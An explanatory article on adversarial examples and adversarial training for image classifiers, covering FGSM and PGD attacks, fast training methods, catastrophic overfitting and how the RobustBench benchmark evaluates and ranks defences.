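# RobustBench and adversarial training: measuring the robustness of image classifiers and its cost in clean accuracy

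## Adversarial examples and the two accuracies

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In photographs, the best-studied case, a person sees no difference between the original and the altered picture, yet a program that correctly labelled the first a ship may label the second a frog. Adversarial training, in which a network trains on altered images, is the defence that has held up best, but it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public benchmark of the same name that tests such defences under fixed rules and ranks them.

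In April 2026, RobustBench listed 99 entries in its table for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The last was a standard model, meaning a network trained in the ordinary way, with no defence against attack. It is a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network 28 layers deep and ten times as wide as the basic version. It correctly labels 94.78% of the unaltered test photographs, but 0.0% when an attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

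### Classifiers, gradients and datasets

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, represented as a list of numbers, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class y. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The loss is written L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

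The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Training repeatedly computes the gradient with respect to the weights θ and adjusts them slightly to lower the loss. The same algorithm, backpropagation, also computes the gradient with respect to the image x. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses this second gradient to find whether making each colour value in the image brighter or darker would raise the loss.

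Most of the research uses three datasets. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. The version of ImageNet that researchers use for classification has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives its size as about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels hidden, so researchers usually test on the validation set. Attacking all 50,000 validation images would take too much computing time, so RobustBench uses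 a fixed random sample of 5,000.

### The threat model

A claim that a network is robust means little unless it specifies what the attacker may do. This specification is called the threat model, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides it into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. On RobustBench, the attacker's goal is to make the network predict any wrong label. The attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, following the convention in computer security that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design. The attacker can add a change δ to the image, as long as the size of δ is at most ε.

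There are two common ways to measure that size:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ| over all values i

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The ℓ∞ norm limits how much each colour value can change, but lets all of them change at once. The ℓ2 norm limits the total change, measured as Euclidean length. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, RobustBench sets the limit ε at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2; for ImageNet, the ℓ∞ limit is 4/255. The ℓ∞ limits are written as fractions of 255 because computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets a stored value of 100 become anything from 92 to 108. The ℓ2 limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change every value in a CIFAR image by about 2.3 steps, or change a single value by half the full range.

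These limits are conventions. Croce and colleagues took them from earlier papers, where researchers chose them to keep a picture's true label the same. A limit can be too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that once ε exceeds 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture uniformly grey, so no classifier could tell them apart.

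Real attackers need not respect either norm. They may rotate a picture or put a sticker on the object itself. Carlini and colleagues accept that the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 threat models are highly limited, but defend them because they are precise enough to test and because a network that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too. A network that withstands these changes may still fail against a realistic attacker, so a high score on RobustBench does not show that a classifier is safe to use.

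### Clean and robust accuracy

Take n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false. Then

clean accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ f predicts yᵢ at xᵢ ]

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[ f predicts yᵢ at xᵢ + δ ]

Because of the minimum, an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under every permitted change. Since δ = 0 is always a permitted change, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and at ε = 0 the two are equal. Stability alone is not enough, because an image that gets the same wrong answer under every permitted change still counts as an error, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

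### How small changes add up

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered the weakness in deep networks and coined the term adversarial example. The same year, Battista Biggio and colleagues independently showed that an attacker could evade older classifiers in a similar way. Given an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change r that would make the network label x + r as l while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They could solve this problem only approximately, but they still found an adversarial example for every image they tried in every network they studied. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, labelled every altered image an ostrich.

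They also compared these changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the gap with a linear model. Suppose a classifier computes a score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and predicts "ship" when the score is positive and "frog" when it is negative. Changing the input by δ changes the score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker can raise the score most by moving every input by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Reversing these changes lowers the score most. In either case, all the changes push the score in the same direction, and the total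 shift is ε · m · n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs.

For a CIFAR-10 image n is 3,072. If every weight has size 0.01, then at ε = 8/255 the worst-case shift is

3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.96

Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change and keep its size the same. The pushes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only

√3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.02

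The worst-case shift is about 55 times as large as the random one, since the ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, 3,072. A picture with a score of 0.5 is still classified as a ship after the random change, but the worst-case change lowers its score to −0.46, and it is classified as a frog. Doubling the number of inputs of the same kind doubles the worst-case shift but multiplies the random one by only 1.4. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the effect in a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after a worst-case change of 0.25 per pixel.

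### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

In a deep network no single list of weights leads from image to score, but the gradient can stand in for one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient of the loss at the original image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and takes one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

For the linear classifier above, this is exactly the worst case. For a deep network it is an approximation, and a good one only if the loss rises almost linearly up to the edge of the permitted range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close to linear and that this explains why adversarial examples exist. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a direct test. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with 0, so the whole network is made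 up of linear pieces. In the test, an image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. This is evidence against near-linearity as a full explanation. The arithmetic for the linear classifier still shows how small changes to 3,072 inputs can add up to a large change in the output.

If the network bends, it pays to take smaller steps and look again after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues use for ℓ∞, works as follows:

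1. Start at a random point x₀ within ε of the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at the current point xₜ.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest point inside it.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

Steps 2 to 4 make up one formula, in which Π stands for the return to the permitted range:

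xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 and α to 2 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. A pixel value that began at 100 and has reached 107 would move to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. The ℓ2 version steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks δ whenever its length exceeds the limit.

PGD can get stuck on a local peak of the loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated higher peaks that such attacks do not find.

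### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack shows that a network is not robust on an image, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is, since a better attack might succeed. The share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on its robust accuracy. This bound can be loose with a weak attack. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

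An exact answer would require a proof, for each image, that no permitted change works. *Reluplex* (2017) proves that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method has a worst-case running time that stays manageable as networks grow. Each ReLU unit can be on or off, and an exact method may have to work through both cases for many units. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that Reluplex could need a few hours for a single input to a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden units. Tools have improved a great deal since then, and researchers compare them in a yearly competition, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

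Certificates are a kind of proof that takes less computation. The simplest method replaces each input value with the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε and passes the intervals through the network layer by layer. In a linear layer, the half-width of each output interval is the sum of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. For the ship-and-frog classifier, that sum is the same 0.96 as before. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the prediction. The method is conservative because it treats every unit as if it could reach its own worst value regardless of the others, and the intervals widen with depth. It may fail to certify a robust image, so the share of images it certifies is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

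A lower bound on robust accuracy depends on the verification method, just as an upper bound depends on the attack. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares three verification methods on a small CIFAR-10 network trained to minimise the interval bound at ε = 8/255. Interval bounds certified 26.66% of the images, while two methods that usually give tighter bounds certified 17.32% and 8.56%.

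The provable lower bound on robust accuracy can be close to the upper bound from attacks when the training method suits the certificate. Row 92 of the RobustBench table is a five-layer network from the same paper by Zhang and colleagues. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24%, and it correctly classifies 32.64% of the images under AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench runs. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, which differ by 0.4 percentage points, or about 40 of the 10,000 test images. However, its clean accuracy is 44.73%, less than half that of the standard model.

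For networks not trained for certification, the certified share is often far below the true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues therefore leave lower bounds out of the ranking and report only upper bounds. A stronger attack can lower a robust accuracy in the table but never raise it. The standard model in the last row already has a robust accuracy of zero.

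## Madry et al.'s network: how adversarial training works

Row 79 of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, in the April 2026 copy, is a WideResNet-34-10 that Mądry and colleagues presented at a conference in 2018. It classifies 87.14% of clean images correctly and 44.04% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 7.6 points below the standard model's. Later and stronger attacks have taken less than two points off the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured with PGD. Most defences of the time did much worse. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues broke a whole series of them, and adversarial training was among the few that survived, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) recount in *Adversarial Training for Free!*

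### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here E stands for the average over images x with labels y. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker act first. Each image may move anywhere within its permitted range, and the weights have to do well at the worst point in that range:

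min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack on a fixed network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. Mądry and colleagues trace such min-max problems to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about them from 1939 on.

If the worst-case loss on an image is below ln 2, about 0.69, the network gives the correct class more than half of the probability under every permitted change, so no permitted change can make it misclassify the image. But PGD may miss the worst change, so the loss measured in training can be lower than the true worst-case loss.

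### An exact case: logistic regression

With a linear classifier and two classes, anyone can solve the inner problem with pencil and paper. Goodfellow and colleagues worked it out for logistic regression. Let y be +1 for a ship and −1 for a frog, and let the classifier compute the score w·x + b. The margin is

m = y · (w·x + b)

It is positive when the classifier is right, and it grows with confidence. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). The worst change, as in the earlier linear example, moves every input by the full ε, so the worst-case margin is

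m − ε · Σ|wᵢ|

For the ship-and-frog classifier at ε = 8/255, the attack again lowers the margin by 0.96. An image with a margin of 1.5 ends up at about 0.54, so the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class drops from 82% to 63%, and the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.46. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the attacked image, which here is 0.46.

The formula resembles the L1 penalty, a common way to keep weights small by adding a multiple of Σ|wᵢ| to the loss. In adversarial training the same sum sits inside the margin, so its effect fades on images that the classifier gets right with a large margin. For an image with a margin of 6, the loss rises only from 0.002 to 0.006, while an added penalty would stay at full size. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but an L1 penalty with a coefficient of only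 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training images. They also warned that if a model already fits its training data poorly, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

The formula also shows how adversarial training can lower clean accuracy. Increasing a positive weight wᵢ changes the worst-case margin by y·xᵢ − ε per unit of increase. Training therefore favors a larger weight only if y·xᵢ averages more than ε over the training images, with the hard images counting for more. An input with a real but weaker link to the label ends up with zero weight, so the classifier can't use it even on clean images.

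### The training loop

Deep networks have no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with PGD. One round of training on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run seven steps of PGD on each image from a random starting point.
3. Give each altered image the label of its original. A ship is still a ship.
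4. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.
5. Throw the altered images away and draw the next batch.

One random start per image is enough, because each image gets a new one the next time it comes up.

Step 4 treats the changes δ as fixed, although PGD would have ended somewhere else with slightly different weights θ. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the worst change is unique. The gradient of the worst-case loss is then the ordinary gradient at the worst point. In the logistic classifier, for example, the slope of the margin with respect to wᵢ is y·xᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ) when the worst change is held fixed, and differentiating the exact formula gives the same result wherever wᵢ is not zero.

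Neither condition holds exactly in a deep network, because ReLU units put kinks in the loss and PGD finds only local peaks. Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on a kink and that a local peak is still the worst point in some smaller region around it. Their better evidence is that the loss on altered training images fell steadily during training.

### How this differs from ordinary augmentation

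Image classifiers routinely train on pictures that a program has randomly cropped and flipped left to right. Mądry and colleagues did this too, and made their adversarial changes to the cropped and flipped pictures. Crops and flips don't depend on the network, so a program could produce them all before training starts, and they imitate pictures that might appear in a test set. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial examples, by contrast, are unlikely to occur naturally but expose flaws in how the model draws its boundaries. A change that fooled the network before an update may also fail afterward, so step 2 starts afresh each time.

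Training on random changes of the same size gives little protection against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits after randomly adding or subtracting ε at every pixel. FGSM still fooled it on 86.2% of the test digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained only on unaltered digits and 17.9% for one with adversarial training. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, as they did in the linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest thinking of adversarial training as a search through the noisy versions of an image for the few that are hard to classify.

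Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) repeated the comparison on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Under a one-step attack with ε = 8, a network trained on randomly altered images reached 35.0% accuracy, slightly below the 37.9% of a network trained only on unaltered images. A network trained on one-step adversarial examples reached 76.2%.

### Replacing the batch or mixing it

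The loop above never shows the network a clean image, except when PGD happens to stop close to one. Earlier adversarial training used both kinds. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised

½ · L(θ, x, y) + ½ · L(θ, x′, y)

where x′ is the FGSM version of x. On handwritten digits this even helped clean accuracy. The test error of one network fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%.

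Kurakin and colleagues moved the mixture to ImageNet, with batches of 32 images in which they replaced 16 by altered versions. Each altered image counted for 0.3 of a clean one, so the altered images carried about 23% of the total weight. They also varied the number of altered images in the batch. Robustness under a one-step attack with ε = 16 rose quickly at first and then hardly at all, while clean accuracy kept falling:

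| Altered images out of 32 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

The right-hand column overstates the network's robustness, because it shows accuracy against the same one-step attack used in training. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked in many small steps at ε = 16, accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a normally trained network. They also tried training on multi-step examples, but it didn't help, and they suspected that it might require much larger networks.

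Mądry and colleagues drop the clean half because their objective has no term for it. The worst-case loss is never lower than the clean loss, so reducing the worst-case loss lowers an upper bound on the clean loss. That bound can still be high, and the objective doesn't reward the network for doing better on the clean image than on the worst altered one. The later TRADES loss adds a term that does.

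### AdvProp: altered images in the service of clean accuracy

The gain on handwritten digits had not been matched on large datasets until Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) examined batch normalisation in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. Batch normalisation layers, which most convolutional networks contain, subtract each feature's mean and divide by its spread, using statistics from the current batch. If half the batch is altered images, the statistics mix two populations and fit neither. Xie and colleagues suspected that this mismatch was why mixing clean and altered images hurt accuracy.

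Their method, AdvProp, gives the network a second set of normalisation layers. An attack on the network, run with the second set in use, produces the altered images. Clean images pass through the main set and altered images through the second, and the sum of the two losses updates all the other weights, which both kinds of image share. The second set adds only about 0.5% to the parameters of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network from Google, during training and is discarded afterwards.

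On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%. The separate statistics contributed little to this gain, since mixing clean and adversarial images without them already reached 85.1%. Xie and colleagues think that a strong enough network can fit both kinds of image at once, and that their weak attacks, with ε no larger than 4 in most runs, also helped. The separate statistics mattered more on ResNets, an older family of networks. Ordinary adversarial training lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 3.2 points from 76.7%, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. On a ResNet-200, ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and AdvProp raised it by 0.8.

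AdvProp uses adversarial images as data augmentation, like crops and flips, to reduce overfitting, and is not a defence against attacks. Xie and colleagues measured accuracy on clean photographs and on distorted or naturally difficult ones, and found larger gains on the distorted and difficult photographs. AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. At test time every image passes through the main normalisation layers, whose statistics come from clean images alone. Training a network to resist worst-case attacks at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 still lowers its clean accuracy.

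### Network capacity

Mądry and colleagues expected robust classification to need bigger networks. A standard classifier has to put a boundary between points. A robust one has to put it between boxes, one around each point, and a boundary that winds its way between boxes is more complicated. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet and a copy with layers ten times as wide, training each in three ways:

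| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | on FGSM images | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | on PGD images | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | on FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | on PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Widening the network raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points under standard training and by 7.9 points under PGD training, but raised the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy by only 2.1 points. In this experiment, extra capacity mostly reduced the loss of clean accuracy from PGD training, which was 13.3 points in the narrow network and 7.9 in the wide one. PGD training can fail altogether when the network is too small. On handwritten digits, a network with two filters in its first layer and four in its second could learn the task from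 clean images, but after PGD training it predicted the same class for every image.

Kurakin and colleagues saw the same trend in one-step training on ImageNet. They scaled the number of filters in an Inception v3 network from half to double the usual number. As the adversarially trained network grew, its accuracy under a one-step attack came closer to its clean accuracy. Without adversarial training, robustness peaked at an intermediate size and then fell.

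Mądry and colleagues inspected a robust network trained on handwritten digits. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those only set pixels below some threshold to zero. The first layer therefore removes small changes to dark pixels. When they built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

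### What a training step costs

A PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. With K attack steps, each update takes K + 1 forward-backward passes instead of one, or eight for the seven steps of Mądry and colleagues. Shafahi and colleagues timed this seven-step training on CIFAR-10 at 5,418 minutes, nearly four days, against 780 minutes for standard training of the same network. On ImageNet, research groups had resorted to clusters of 53 or 128 GPUs. AdvProp also needs extra computation. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that shortening AdvProp's training schedule to compensate severely hurt its accuracy, and proposed a variant that needs less computation.

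Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the backward pass for a weight update can also compute the gradient with respect to the image with almost no extra computation. Their "free" training uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the changes δ, which move by a full FGSM step. Each pass gives an image only one attack step, so they repeat each batch m times in a row and divide the number of epochs (passes through the training set) by m to keep the total number of backward passes constant. Each new batch starts from the changes left over from the previous one.

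With m = 8, free training took 785 minutes. The network scored 85.96% on clean images and 46.82% under twenty PGD steps, while Mądry and colleagues' network scored 87.25% and 45.84% in the same test. The choice of m trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy. With m = 2, the network scored 91.45% clean and 33.92% robust.

Free training did less well against AutoAttack. The RobustBench entry, also a WideResNet-34-10, has a clean accuracy of 86.11% and a robust accuracy of 41.47%, which are 1.0 and 2.6 points below those of Madry et al.'s network. That is still a good result for about a seventh of the computing time.

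### Fast training and catastrophic overfitting

FGSM needs the least computation of the attacks because it takes a single step. The table of narrow and wide networks suggests that training on it does not work, since both FGSM-trained networks scored 0.0% under PGD. They also did better on FGSM images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues found the same effect on ImageNet, with 88.7% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8 and 76.6% on clean images, and named it label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable change to the image, and the network learns to identify the label from that change.

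*Fast is better than free* (2020), by Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter, made one-step training work by moving the image to a random point within the permitted range before the gradient step. Each update then takes two passes instead of eight. Their network on RobustBench is a PreActResNet-18, which is much smaller than a WideResNet-34-10. It has 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% robust accuracy, the latter less than a point below Mądry and colleagues'.

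Partway through training with this method, robustness to multi-step attacks can suddenly collapse to near zero, while the network remains robust to the single-step attack it trains on. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robustness that also affects PGD training.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded one such collapse during FGSM training without a random start. Accuracy under ten PGD steps fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan repeated the run, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the fall took 75 batches. In another run, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. In the same interval, the direction of the training attack lost all resemblance to the direction PGD would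 take. The one-step attack had stopped working, so the network was in effect training on clean images, which improved its clean accuracy. Weak attacks at test time also fail to reveal the problem. After the collapse, the network's robust accuracy was 86% under a three-step attack with small steps. This is a case of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist.

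The random start makes a collapse less likely but does not rule it out. In the doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) shows a random-start run at ε = 16/255 collapsing in its ninth epoch. Lin attributes the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples, training images on which the attack step fails to mislead the network as it should. Training on a few of them distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them and distorts the boundary further. One remedy in the thesis is a penalty that limits their number. Another perturbs the weights during training to break up shortcuts that let the network resist the single-step attack without becoming robust.

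*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features it had learned to share between classes. This describes the damage well, but it doesn't show that the loss comes before the collapse. Also in 2025, Jie-Chao Zhao and colleagues proposed setting the attack's step size for each image according to how well the random noise lines up with the gradient. *SORA* (2026) groups this with other adaptive step-size methods. LIET, another 2025 method, removes label information during training, which recalls the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a trigger pattern in the training data and the network learns to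 respond to it.

It is hard to tell from the individual papers which remedy works best, because each uses its own networks and schedules. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reran more than twenty methods with the same ResNet-18, the same 100 epochs and no extra images. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Time |
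|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 s |
| FGSM, no random start | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |

LIET comes within half a point of the best PGD result in 37% of the time, and matches it on the harder Tiny-ImageNet dataset. The FGSM row makes the method look better than it is, because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, so a run that collapses late is scored on its state before the collapse. Averages can also hide large differences between runs. The random-start runs had a standard deviation of 5.3 points under AutoAttack, compared with 0.15 for LIET.

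Pan's explanation for the collapse is that the training loss does not push the weights back to robust values. Pan tested weights along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout training, to the current weights after the collapse. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Unlike earlier fixes, which change the attack or the loss, Pan's fix resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best value.

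A one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs didn't collapse in any of four runs with this guard, and its mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. A run takes about an hour, half as long as PGD training. But the guard never fired in three of those four runs, so the evidence for it on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from the fourth, where it fired three times and the run finished at 50.61%. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the same run ended at 7.94%. The guard also doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the running average drifts along with the weights. In one collapsed run of the underlying method, validation accuracy under PGD stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared, so a guard based on validation accuracy would miss that collapse.

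## RobustBench: what the benchmark fixes

In 2020, each paper in the field tested its own method in its own way, the same problem that Pan and Yao later found among fast training methods. Croce and colleagues note that more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had appeared, and it was often unclear which defences made networks more robust and which only made the usual attacks fail. Researchers chose the attack used to test their own defence, including its step size and number of steps, and a poor choice made the defence look stronger than it was. Croce and colleagues list one CIFAR-10 network that had 58% robust accuracy in its own paper but 53.42% under AutoAttack.

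Before RobustBench, two NeurIPS competitions, in 2017 and 2018, identified the most robust models of the time, but each closed on a fixed date. The benchmark DEEPSEC tested many defences against many attacks, but it averaged results over attacks instead of taking the worst result, and it tested networks under threat models other than those they had been trained for. The website RobustML collected published claims of robustness and relied on volunteers to test them with attacks, but this happened too rarely to keep the site current.

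### One test for every network

RobustBench keeps everything the same except the network. Each table has one dataset and one threat model, with the limits on ε given earlier. The attack is always AutoAttack, which runs its four attacks one after another, each on the images the network still classifies correctly. It has no settings to tune, so nobody can weaken it by choosing a bad step size. Croce and colleagues run it independently of the people who trained the network. They have said they will replace it if another attack without settings proves consistently stronger with a similar amount of computation.

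AutoAttack starts from random points, so its results vary slightly between runs. Croce and colleagues evaluated four networks with four random seeds each, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most 0.018 points, so this randomness hardly affects the ranking. Randomness in training has a larger effect. Each row of a table is a single trained network, and a second run of the same recipe would give a slightly different one. Runs of LIET, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, so a lead of a tenth of a point is weak evidence that one method beats another.

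Evaluating a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one GPU, and evaluating a much smaller ResNet-18 on the ImageNet sample took 1.6 hours. Less robust networks take less time to evaluate, because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it has found an adversarial example.

The test is less uniform on ImageNet, where networks use images at different resolutions. RobustBench treats resolution as part of a network's design and applies the same perturbation limit of 4/255 to every network. A larger image gives the attacker more values to change, so two networks in the same table may face somewhat different attacks.

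### Rules for entry

RobustBench accepts only classifiers on which a standard attack has a fair chance of working. It has three conditions.

RobustBench generally requires classifiers to have non-zero gradients with respect to the image. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before passing the image to the network. Changing a value by one step usually leaves the rounded image unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives FGSM and PGD no direction in which to change the image. The adversarial examples still exist. A value of 47 rounds to 32 and 49 rounds to 64, so a change of two steps can alter the network's input by 32. An attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth function when computing the gradient, a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). But the right replacement depends on the defence, so BPDA is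 hard to build into a fixed test.

The classifier must also be deterministic, meaning that the same image always gives the same output. If a defence adds random noise, the gradient varies from one attack step to the next. Attackers usually average it over many random draws, but this is not always enough. The noise also makes robust accuracy harder to define, since the network may classify the same altered image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

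Finally, the classifier must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Defense-GAN, for example, searches step by step among the images a generative model can produce for the one closest to the input, and classifies that image instead. To compute a gradient, an attacker would have to work backwards through the whole search, which is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation, so testing defences of this sort requires attacks built by hand.

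A submission also needs a public paper describing the method, and the researchers must share the checkpoint, the file of trained weights, though they may ask RobustBench to keep it private. If they have run AutoAttack themselves, RobustBench allows an entry without a checkpoint for a time, but marks it as unverified and may remove it later. According to the instructions from Croce and colleagues, researchers submit by opening a request on the code-sharing site GitHub, running the benchmark's program on their network and filling in a form that includes the robust accuracy reported in their paper.

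### Reading a row

Row 11 of the ℓ∞ table for CIFAR-10, in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, shows what each column holds:

| Column | Row 11 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 11 | Position by best known robust accuracy |
| Method | *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* | Title of the paper, with notes underneath |
| Standard accuracy | 92.23% | Clean accuracy |
| AutoAttack robust accuracy | 66.58% | Share of images still correct after AutoAttack |
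| Best known robust accuracy | 66.56% | Lowest figure that any attack has reached |
| AutoAttack evaluation potentially unreliable | No | Warning flag |
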